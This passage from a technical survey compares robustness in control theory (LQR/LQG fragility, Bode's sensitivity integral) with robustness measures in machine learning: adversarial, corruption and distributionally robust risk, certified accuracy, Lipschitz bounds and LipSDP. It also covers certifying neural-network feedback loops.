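| 0.40 | 0.318 | 43% | 1.40 |

Raising k from 0.20 to 0.21 increases the tolerated error in a by 10%, from 0.10 to 0.11, and raises the cost by only 0.3%. The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so the first step away from the optimum adds little to the cost and later steps add more.

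Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove a general version of this for controllers that measure the whole state. They add a second disturbance to the random noise, chosen by an imaginary adversary to make the cost as large as possible. The adversary is penalized γ² for each unit of energy it uses, so a small γ means a strong adversary and a more cautious controller. They then bound how much the cautious controller's cost exceeds LQR's when there is no adversary. Once γ is large enough, both the upper and lower bounds on this extra cost shrink as 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ divides the extra cost by about 16. This is because the controller's gains differ from the LQR gains by an amount proportional to 1/γ², and the extra cost grows with the square of that difference.

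The average performance lost in exchange for robustness also depends on the plant. The upper bound on this loss is large if the inputs have little influence over some part of the state, and the lower bound is large if disturbances can easily move the closed loop. On the same plant, the ratio between the losses at γ = 2 and γ = 4 may be close to 16, but two different plants can have very different losses at the same γ.

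A year later, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy measurements in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. For a controller that must both estimate the state and control it, as in Doyle's example, they have only numerical experiments. In these, weak influence over the state and poor measurements of it make each other's effects worse. Their proofs also assume an adversary that is penalized for the energy it uses. They conjecture that if the adversary instead has a fixed energy limit, the performance lost in exchange for robustness depends on the same properties of the plant.

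### Learning the controller from data

If engineers estimate the plant from data, the size of the model error depends on how much data they have. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from a slightly wrong model still stabilises the true plant if the error is small enough, and that the extra cost is then at most proportional to the square of the error. This is consistent with Doyle's result because how small the error must be depends on the plant. In his example with f = d = 10, a 1% error in the gain is already too large. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) studies a robust design that allows for the model error, and proves that for small errors its relative extra cost is at most proportional to the error. The plain LQG design therefore has the better bound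 when the error is very small, but comparing upper bounds does not show which controller has the lower cost.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to any method of turning N recorded runs into a fixed linear controller. For large N, in the worst case over plants very close to the true one, the expected extra cost is at least

(1/4) × (sensitivity of the cost to the unknown parameter) / (N × information per run).

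The sensitivity is the second derivative of the cost with respect to the parameter used in the design, and the information measures how precisely one run determines the parameter. With several unknown parameters, both are matrices. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then applying LQG comes within a factor of two of this bound when N is large.

In one variant of Doyle's plant, σ is both the weight on the squared input and the variance of the sensor noise. As σ falls, the sensitivity grows as σ^(−3/2), while the information per run and the optimal cost approach constants. If σ is 100 times smaller, learning the controller to the same accuracy therefore takes about 1,000 times as many runs, even though the sensor is less noisy and the optimal cost hardly changes. The sensitivity grows at the same rate in a stable version of the plant, so the problem can also occur in stable plants.

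The bound assumes that the model has the right form. If the form is wrong, more data does not remove the error. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues give an example in which the learner fits one entry of the input matrix correctly, but another entry is fixed at a value off by ε. The extra cost then stays at roughly ε² times the sensitivity no matter how many runs there are, and the sensitivity can be arbitrarily large.

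### Bode's sensitivity integral

Some fragility comes from the plant, and no controller can remove it. Hendrik Bode found a constraint on the sensitivity function S for plants that are stable without control, and later researchers extended it to unstable plants. The extended version holds for every stable linear loop whose loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies. Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, gives it as

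the integral of ln |S| over all frequencies from zero to infinity = π × (the sum of the plant's unstable poles),

assuming that the controller itself is stable. An unstable pole is the rate at which some part of the plant's motion grows without control, and "fast enough" means at least as fast as one over the frequency squared. If the plant is stable, the integral is zero, so a controller that reduces errors at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, made this limit the subject of a lecture. According to *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, he called it "conservation of sensitivity dirt". With unstable poles, the amplification has to outweigh the reduction.

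Doyle's plant has two unstable poles, both equal to 1, so the integral is 2π for every controller that meets the conditions. With the LQG controller for f = d = 10, |S| is above 1 at every frequency and reaches 101 for constant signals. With the LQR controller, |S| never exceeds 1. This is possible because the loop gain falls only as one over the frequency, which adds a negative term to Frazzoli's formula and brings the integral to −3π. In any real loop, motors, amplifiers and sensors add lags that make the loop gain fall faster. Even a tiny lag brings the integral back to 2π, so |S| has to rise above 1 at some frequency. This is another reason not to rely on the LQR margins.

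The integral limits robustness because real equipment stops responding above some frequency Ω, and |S| is about 1 beyond it. A controller must therefore fit the amplification below Ω instead of spreading it thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. The average of ln |S| up to Ω is then 2π/Ω, so the peak of |S| is at least exp(2π/Ω). For Doyle's plant, the peak must be at least 1.9 if Ω is 10 radians per second, 3.5 if it is 5, and 23 if it is 2. With a peak of 23, PC comes within 1/23 of −1, and no linear controller, including LQG and H-infinity designs, can do better with that equipment.

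Changing the plant can improve robustness when changing the controller would not. If an engineer rebuilds Doyle's plant so that its unstable poles are at 0.5 instead of 1, the minimum peak at Ω = 5 falls from 3.5 to 1.9. In *The driver and the engineer* (2020), Bernat, Chen and colleagues, including Doyle, compare reinforcement learning to a racing driver and robust control to the engineer who builds the car. They argue that robust control may have had more impact by showing which sensors, motors and computers a machine needs than by producing controllers. They support this with an analogy and a deliberately simple model, and the two roles overlap, since Venkataraman and Seiler obtained better margins by changing only how the controller was trained. But that training cannot lower the minimum peak that the plant and its equipment impose on a linear policy.

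## What machine learning means by robustness

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) analysed how machine-learning researchers use the word "robust". They describe robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which varies. A complete claim also includes limits on how far the modifier may vary and how much the target may change. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, build on this account, with a model's predictive performance as the target and its input data as the modifier. A model is then robust if its performance stays at or above a tolerated level for every variation within a stated range. The tolerated level depends on how the model is used, so a larger loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a spam filter than in a model that supports doctors' decisions.

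This definition resembles the one from control theory, where a property has to hold for every plant in a set. But a model's performance is an average over examples, while a property such as stability belongs to a single loop. Many of the measures in use also average over the variations, instead of requiring performance to hold up under every one.

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable under any change to its input. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore treat good performance on ordinary data as a precondition for robustness.

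### The worst change to each example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. As before, write v for the input, z for its label, g for the model and ℓ for the loss. The adversarial risk is

R_adv(g) = E[ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(v + δ), z) ],

where δ is the change to the input and ε is the largest size allowed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this formula with the peak norm and ε = 8/255, so each colour value in a photograph may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The maximum is inside the average, so an opponent can choose a different δ for each example but cannot choose the examples.

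A small dataset shows how adversarial risk can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Each input is a pair of numbers, p and q, and the label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For either label, p equals z in 90% of the examples and −z in the rest, while q is always 0.1z. Classifier A returns the sign of q and makes no mistakes. Classifier B returns the sign of p and is wrong 10% of the time.

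If an opponent can change each number by up to 0.2, he can reverse the sign of q in every example, so A's adversarial risk with zero-one loss is 100%. He cannot reverse the sign of p, so B's adversarial risk is still 10%. If ε is 0.05 instead, he cannot reverse either sign, and A is better on both measures.

Random changes do much less harm. If the change to q is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, A is wrong only a quarter of the time. The difference grows with the number of inputs, like the gap between the largest and the typical sum in Recht's coin-flip example. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so the largest sum would be 3,072 and the typical sum about 55. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless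 they are large.

Probabilistic robustness asks a model to withstand most changes instead of all of them. One version of the risk is

R_ρ(g) = the probability of drawing an example for which more than a share ρ of the changes δ make g wrong.

In the toy dataset, 25% of random changes mislead A, so its risk is zero if ρ is 30% and 100% if ρ is 10%. The researcher has to choose both ρ and the distribution of δ. These choices make sense for sensor noise, whose distribution an engineer can measure, but not for an opponent, who will look for the few changes that work.

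### Corruptions and new data

To test a model against bad weather or a poor camera, researchers usually apply a fixed list of corruptions to the test images, such as fog, each at five levels of severity. The corruption risk is

the average, over the corruptions c and severities s on the list, of E[ℓ(g(c_s(v)), z)],

where c_s(v) is the image v with corruption c at severity s. There is no maximum in the formula, so a model can do badly on one corruption and still have a good score.

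A researcher also has to decide whether to score the accuracy that remains or the accuracy lost. Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose measures Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, score both by comparing each model with AlexNet, an early neural network for images. The accuracies in the table are for ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and come from *RobustBench*, a public collection of models and robustness scores by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

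| | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.7% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 39.5% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 37.2 | 35.1 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 51% | 38% |

ResNet-50 makes 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, so it is more robust by corruption error. Relative corruption error compares how much each model's error rises from clean to corrupted images, and by that measure ResNet-50 is about 6% worse. Someone choosing between the two models for use in fog should still pick ResNet-50, because they need correct answers more than a small drop in accuracy from clean images.

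A model that is robust to small adversarial changes may not be robust to corruptions such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. A model with ordinary training classified 74.4% of them correctly. Three models trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. But adversarial training does help on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

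In natural distribution shift, the new data come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, rather than from a program that alters old images. If Q is the new distribution, the risk is E_Q[ℓ(g(v), z)], an ordinary expected risk with Q in place of the original distribution. Researchers estimate it by collecting labelled examples from the new source.

Models with higher accuracy on the original test set often have higher accuracy on the new data too, so a high score there may only mean that a model is good in general. Effective robustness takes this into account:

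effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the original data).

Here β is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many other models, and it predicts a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on the original data. Suppose that models with 90% accuracy on the original data usually score 80% on the new data, and models with 80% usually score 68%. If a special training method lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80% on the original data and from 80% to 72% on the new data, its effective robustness rises from zero to 4 points. Ben Braiek and Khomh call the change in accuracy on the new data, here −8 points, relative robustness, and say that both effective and relative robustness should be positive in a robust model.

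### The worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust risk covers a whole set 𝒬 of possible sources:

R_DR(g) = max over all Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(g(v), z)].

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of photographs taken by day and 20% of those taken at night. If 5% of the photographs are taken at night, its expected risk is 1.95%. If 𝒬 contains every mixture with up to half night photographs, its distributionally robust risk is 10.5%. A second model that is wrong on 4% of both kinds has a higher expected risk on the original mixture but a much lower distributionally robust risk. A researcher can calculate the robust risk for such a set from the error rate for each group, but she needs enough night photographs to estimate the error rate on them.

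Adversarial risk is a special case. Let 𝒬 contain every distribution that results from moving each example by at most ε and keeping its label. In the worst of these distributions, every example is at its own worst position, so the risk equals the adversarial risk. If the opponent must apply one δ to all the examples, A's error on the toy dataset is at most 50%. Adding 0.2 to q makes A misclassify the examples labelled −1 but not those labelled 1.

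The next table applies the definitions to the two toy classifiers. The corruptions are adding 0.2 to both numbers, subtracting 0.2 from both, and halving both. For the distributionally robust risk, p may equal the label in 50% to 100% of the examples, while q stays as it was.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0% | 10% |
| Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 | 100% | 10% |
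| Worst single change applied to all examples, ε = 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| Average over three corruptions | 33% | 10% |
| Probabilistic risk, ρ = 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Probabilistic risk, ρ = 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Distributionally robust risk | 0% | 50% |

Classifier A relies on a small but dependable signal, and B on a large signal that is sometimes wrong. Which is more robust depends on whether the user expects someone to tamper with the numbers or expects p to become less reliable.

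### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

Brau and colleagues define a classifier's robust accuracy as the probability that it classifies an example correctly and that no change to the example of size up to ε alters its answer. With zero-one loss, this equals 1 minus the adversarial risk. Nobody can check every such change for a large neural network, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

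The upper estimate of robust accuracy comes from an attack, a program that searches for a harmful δ. In the common projected-gradient method, the program calculates how the loss depends on each colour value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value that has gone too far back to the allowed limit, and repeats. The search can miss a harmful δ, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy on the same images.

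Croce and colleagues illustrate this with 50 images, of which their example model classifies 46 correctly. The same model classifies 29 correctly under a basic attack, 27 under a stronger one, and 26 with another attack added, because each step improves the search for inputs the model misclassifies.

Researchers have sometimes badly overestimated robustness because they tested models with weak attacks. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. According to the benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, a large study found that AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. On the 2020 version of the leaderboard, four proposed defences had 89% to 94% accuracy on clean images and between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also miss harmful changes, so when another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard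 shows the lower figure. The leaderboard excludes certain designs, such as models that add randomness to their calculations, because these often make harmful changes harder to find without making the model much more robust.

The estimate from below comes from a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed δ changes the answer. Certified accuracy counts only the test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The model may also be robust on images where the proof fails, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

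certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 images correctly, an attack leaves 62 correct, and a certifier proves that 45 stay correct under any allowed perturbation. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 62%, because the 17 images that withstood the attack but were not certified may or may not be robust. Control engineers similarly bound the structured singular value from above and below.

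A certifier that always settles the question is usually impractical. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. Faster methods prove a weaker statement, use a bound on how much the network can amplify changes, or take the model's most common prediction across many noisy copies of the image. The last method, randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

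A certificate for a single input shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misclassifies a horse as a dog, a certifier may prove that the model also classifies every nearby image as a dog. The lower bound also fails if the certifier has a bug, and a proof about real numbers does not necessarily hold for a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a program certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, while attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share.

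### Scores in 2026

Croce and colleagues list the following best results among the models that RobustBench distributes, as of May 2026.

| Dataset and allowed change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack or corruption |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, peak norm up to 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, energy norm up to 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, peak norm up to 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
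| ImageNet, peak norm up to 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10, list of corruptions | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| ImageNet, list of corruptions | 81.38% | 67.55% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model used as a reference has 94.78% accuracy on clean images, 73.46% on corrupted ones and 0.00% under either kind of attack. The six models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier, so the table does not cover the newest methods. But in October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result under attack for CIFAR-10 in the peak norm.

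Earlier progress was faster. On the 2020 leaderboard, a model from 2018 scored 44.04% on that test, and the best model scored 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current leader, used 300 million artificial images to gain about 3 points over the previous best. They also fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Better training methods than the ones they studied could make this forecast obsolete.

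People do not reach 100% on this test either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. About a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. The formula for adversarial risk keeps the label z fixed when δ changes the image, so if an altered horse now looks like a different animal to most people, the test wrongly counts a model that agrees with them as mistaken and understates its robustness.

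### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe that a model has to give up some accuracy on clean data to become robust. This is provably true in the toy dataset with ε = 0.2. A classifier that makes no mistakes on clean data must return 1 when p = 1 and q = 0.1, and −1 when p = 1 and q = −0.1. These two inputs differ by only 0.2, so the opponent can make the classifier answer wrongly by turning either into the other. The same holds when p = −1, so every classifier with an expected risk of zero has an adversarial risk of 100%. B has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 10%, because the opponent can set q to zero in every example, and no classifier can do better using only p.

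But the proof depends on the size of ε. If inputs with different labels always differ by more than 2ε, no input can lie within ε of both classes. A classifier can then assign each class's label to every input within ε of that class, which makes both its risks zero. Robustness and accuracy do not conflict in such data, although a training method may fail to find that classifier or may need far more examples to find it.

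There is strong evidence that robustness to altered inputs comes with lower accuracy on clean, real images in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate in the peak norm and 3.5 points less accurate in the energy norm. The difference was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, by about 0.4 points each time. One of these comparisons used only a related design. The other was on ImageNet, where a test on 5,000 images, the number in RobustBench's example, has a margin of error of more than a point either way.

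The models come from different laboratories, which used different data and training settings, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference adversarial training itself causes. It also cannot show that robustness must reduce clean accuracy. The robust model from 2018 had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under attack, while the leader in 2026 has 93.68% and 73.71%, so researchers have improved both. A hybrid of a robust network and an ordinary one reaches 95.19% and 69.71%, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary reference model. The trade-off is therefore better evidence about current training methods than about a fixed limit.

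Whether the leader's lower clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur and on the model one would otherwise use. Compared with the reference model, which has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the leader makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. Compared with Bunzel's best ordinary model, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, that threshold rises to about 7%, assuming the ordinary model also fails on every attacked image. Someone who compared the leader only with the reference model would therefore adopt the leader too readily, which supports Bunzel's argument that papers on robustness should report the accuracy of good ordinary models.

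### The definitions beside the control form

In control theory, a typical claim of robust performance is that

‖output‖ ≤ γ ‖w‖ for every plant in the uncertainty set and every disturbance w,

where γ is the largest gain allowed. The table sets this beside the measures from machine learning.

| Claim or measure | What it says about the changes | What it says about the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Robust performance | Every disturbance | Every plant in the set |
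| Adversarial risk | Worst δ for each example | Average over examples |
| Probabilistic risk | More than a share ρ of the δ cause an error | Share of examples |
| Corruption risk | Average over a fixed list | Average over examples |
| Risk under natural shift | One new distribution | Average over examples |
| Distributionally robust risk | Worst distribution in a set | Average over examples |

The running example shows how much averaging over cases matters. For a between 1.05 and 1.15, the loop with k = 0.2 failed the earlier requirement of a gain below 15, but only because of the plants with a above 1.133. Scoring the loop as adversarial risk scores a classifier would mean averaging over plants instead of examples. If a is uniformly distributed over this range, five-sixths of the plants meet the requirement, so the loop would have a "robust accuracy" of 83%. Both calculations use the worst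 disturbance for each plant, but the control requirement must also hold for every plant.

Machine-learning researchers cannot replace their average with a requirement that covers every input, because an input next to the point where a classifier switches labels always has a neighbour that the classifier gives the other label. They can instead require robustness for every example in a list, or for every input that can actually occur, as A achieves in the toy dataset when ε is 0.05.

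The order of averaging and taking the worst case also matters, whereas "for every plant and every disturbance" means the same in either order. The average of the worst cases can be larger than the worst average. For classifier A, the error is 100% if the opponent can choose a new δ for each example and 50% if he has to choose one δ for all of them.

Control theory also has claims with the same form as distributionally robust risk. Under white noise of unit intensity, the average squared state in the running example is at most 10.3 for every a between 1.05 and 1.15. This bound averages over disturbances and then takes the worst case over plants. In the control claim the plant varies, and it determines how each input from the controller affects later measurements. In the machine-learning measures the data varies instead, and changing one example does not affect the next unless the model's own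 actions shift the data it receives.

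## Lipschitz constants and algorithmic stability as measures common to both fields

Despite these differences, the two fields share a measure of sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant of a model g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(v) − g(v′)‖ ≤ L ‖v − v′‖ for every pair of inputs v and v′.

For a network without memory, the Lipschitz constant L is also the incremental gain. Suppose the network receives one input per step. The Lipschitz inequality holds at every step, so squaring it and adding up the steps shows that the energy norm of the difference between two output signals is at most L times that of the difference between the input signals. No smaller constant works, because two input signals can differ at just one step, where the network can amplify their difference almost L times.

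Machine-learning researchers use the Lipschitz constant to prove that a small enough change in the input cannot change a classifier's label, and control engineers use it to prove that a feedback loop is stable. The constant also limits how much the expected loss can rise when the data distribution shifts. A related measure, algorithmic stability, describes how much replacing one training example changes a trained model's loss.

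### A radius within which the label cannot change

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its margin on an image is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the energy norm, a change δ to the image moves the list by at most L‖δ‖. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which narrows it by √2 L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

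‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

This certificate requires an upper bound on L. A simple network alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a function such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix amplifies differences by at most its norm, the largest singular value, and a rectifier never amplifies them, so L is at most the product of the matrix norms. Three layers of norm 2 give L ≤ 8, and a margin of 4 then certifies a radius of 4/(8√2), or about 0.35. In the greyscale image of 10,000 pixels from the first section, this radius covers a change of 0.35 to a single pixel, or a change of 0.0035 to every pixel, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

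A large margin does not by itself show that a network is robust, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of size 0.07 to the photograph was enough to eliminate it, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, although its margin was only 0.34.

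### Why the product bound is loose

The product of the norms can be far larger than the true constant because successive layers may amplify different directions most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 4, but applying both leaves every pair of numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

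*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with random weights, which is how training usually starts. For very wide networks without bias terms, it determines L up to a constant factor. The resulting formula grows by only about 50% between 10 and 1,000 hidden layers. The product bound for the same networks grows about 2.8-fold with each layer, so ten layers multiply it by more than 30,000. The result does not cover trained networks, because training changes the weights.

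Calculating L exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out. But researchers can tighten the bound with a tool from control theory, the quadratic constraint, which describes a component by an inequality between products of its signals. If the input of a rectifier changes by a and its output by b, then b lies between 0 and a, and therefore

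b(a − b) ≥ 0.

This is a stronger condition than a gain of 1, because it also rules out an output that moves in the opposite direction to the input.

A network with two rectifiers shows how the constraint helps. Let

g(v) = max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as v does and is flat elsewhere. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Suppose v changes by a and the two rectifiers' outputs change by b and c. The network's output then changes by b − c, and multiplying out confirms that

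a² − (b − c)² = 2b(a − b) + 2c(a − c) + (a − b − c)².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the quadratic constraints, and the last is a square. The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, so L is at most 1.

For larger networks, a computer searches for a similar proof. It chooses a nonnegative multiplier for each rectifier (both were 2 above) and looks for the smallest L² for which the remainder cannot be negative. This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, called LipSDP. It works for any network whose activation functions have slopes between two fixed numbers, as rectifiers do (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). *Novel Quadratic Constraints*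 extends it to sorting functions, which do not meet this condition.

LipSDP can still overestimate L. The network max(0, v) − max(0, −v) returns v, so its constant is 1. But the constraints treat the two rectifiers separately and allow both to have slope 1 for the same change in v, so LipSDP gives 2, the same as the product bound. LipSDP also needs much more computation. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on it are generally far less practical than the product bound for deep and wide networks.

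### Networks built to have a small constant

A designer can fix a bound on L before training instead of estimating L afterwards. In their tutorial of October 2026, Brau and colleagues describe networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. Computing a certificate then takes a single evaluation of the network.

One way to build such a network is to add a training penalty that pushes the singular values of each matrix towards 1, but the bound then holds only approximately. Designers can get an exact bound by computing each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1, or by using a training method that moves only between matrices whose singular values all equal 1. Training must also reward large margins, because otherwise the certificates are valid but close to zero.

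The bound on L need not prevent a network from fitting the data. On a bounded set of inputs, certain rectifier networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function whose constant is at most 1. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. More training data also raises certified accuracy, by about 5% for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set.

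Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an input, also controls a Lipschitz constant. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ after a fixed rescaling, regardless of the original network. The guarantee is only probabilistic because a computer has to estimate the smoothed score from samples.

These methods do not yet work well for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so, like the squaring device in the section on gain, they have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Some researchers have replaced attention with layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the older convolutional networks. Even for simpler networks, the computed L can be too small, and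 the radius therefore too large, because a common method for computing a matrix norm approaches it from below and may be stopped too early.

### The network as a controller

Now let a network control the plant

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = g(x(t)).

A constant input of 1 drives the state towards 2, and the plant's gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. By the small-gain theorem, applied to incremental gains, the loop is stable if the network's Lipschitz constant L is below 0.5, in the sense that two runs from different starting states approach each other. If the states differ by d, the plant contributes 0.5d to the next difference and the network at most L|d|, so the next difference is at most (0.5 + L)|d|, which is less than |d| when L < 0.5.

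The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The table shows several controllers for this plant and for the unstable plant of the running example.

| Plant | Controller | Lipschitz constant | Closed-loop factor | Small-gain test | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | u = −0.4x | 0.4 | 0.1 | Passes | Yes |
| a = 0.5 | u = −1.2x | 1.2 | −0.7 | Fails | Yes |
| a = 0.5 | u = +1.2x | 1.2 | 1.7 | Fails | No |
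| a = 1.1 | u = −0.2x | 0.2 | 0.9 | Does not apply | Yes |
| a = 1.1 | u = 0 | 0 | 1.1 | Does not apply | No |

The small-gain test ignores signs (see the section on stability margins), so it treats −1.2x and +1.2x the same, whereas a quadratic constraint can distinguish them. If the ratio of output change to input change always lies between −1.4 and 0.4, the difference between two runs shrinks by at least 10% at every step. To pass the small-gain test, the ratio would have to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

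The last row shows that a network can be insensitive to its input without stabilizing the plant. A network that always returns the same output has L = 0, but on the plant with a = 1.1, the difference between any two runs grows by 10% per step, as it would without a controller. No network with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1 can stabilize this plant, because the plant adds 10% to every difference and the network can remove at most L times the difference. Lowering L improves a classifier's certificate if the margin stays the same, but the controller of an unstable plant needs some minimum sensitivity.

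Insensitivity can be unhelpful even when the plant is stable. With a = 0.5 and a constant output of 10, the loop passes the small-gain test, and every run settles at 20 whatever the reference is.

### Certifying a loop with a large network

For a larger network, an engineer can write a quadratic constraint for every neuron and combine them with the plant's equations in one semidefinite program. This keeps all the information about signs, but the program grows with the network. She can instead represent the whole network by its Lipschitz constant and apply the small-gain theorem, which is fast but crude.

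Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, propose a method in between. A fast Lipschitz estimator handles all the layers except the last. A much smaller matrix inequality then combines its result with the last layer, the plant and a description of the plant's uncertainty. The size of this inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the number of layers. The two calculations share matrices that record how the network's inputs and outputs change together, and the method adjusts these matrices over several rounds. Small gain is the special case in which the matrices contain no information except L.

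The method bounds the incremental gain from disturbances to a chosen output. Wang and colleagues compare pairs of runs because the biases in a network's layers can shift the loop's equilibrium or leave it without one. One test simulates a 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another. Its controller is an LQR design with a correction from a network that has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each thruster's strength may be off by up to 5%. Another test uses an artificial plant with five state variables and networks of different depths, with 50 neurons per layer. The table gives the lowest bound on the incremental gain from each approach.

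| Approach | Docking | Artificial plant, 60 layers | Artificial plant, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full semidefinite program | 1.15 | 7.68 | Out of memory |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.23 | 7.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 1.79 | 9.20 | 10.29 |

On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full program already failed at 80 layers. On the docking problem, the new method's upper bound was within 7% of the full program's, whereas the small-gain bound was 56% higher. The true gains may be smaller than any of these bounds. The docking bounds also combine positions and velocities in one norm, so they are useful for comparing the methods but would change with the units.

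The proof assumes that the plant is linear apart from the stated uncertainty, and that the network is feedforward with activation functions whose slopes are between 0 and 1. If the search finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable. A certificate shows that runs without disturbances approach each other, but not that they settle at a fixed point. Wang and colleagues construct a loop with time-varying uncertainty that meets their condition and never settles. If one run settles, all the others settle at the same point.

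### When the data move

Lipschitz constants also connect worst-case sensitivity to expected loss. Suppose a model has a known average loss on distribution P, and someone will use it on distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance by which one has to move examples from P to turn them into examples from Q. If this distance is at most r, and moving an example changes its loss by at most Λ per unit of distance, then

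E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + rΛ,

because no example's loss rises by more than Λ times the distance it moves. By a theorem that Brau and colleagues cite, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the Wasserstein distance is also the largest difference between the two averages that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have. The bound is therefore the best possible for someone who knows only r and Λ.

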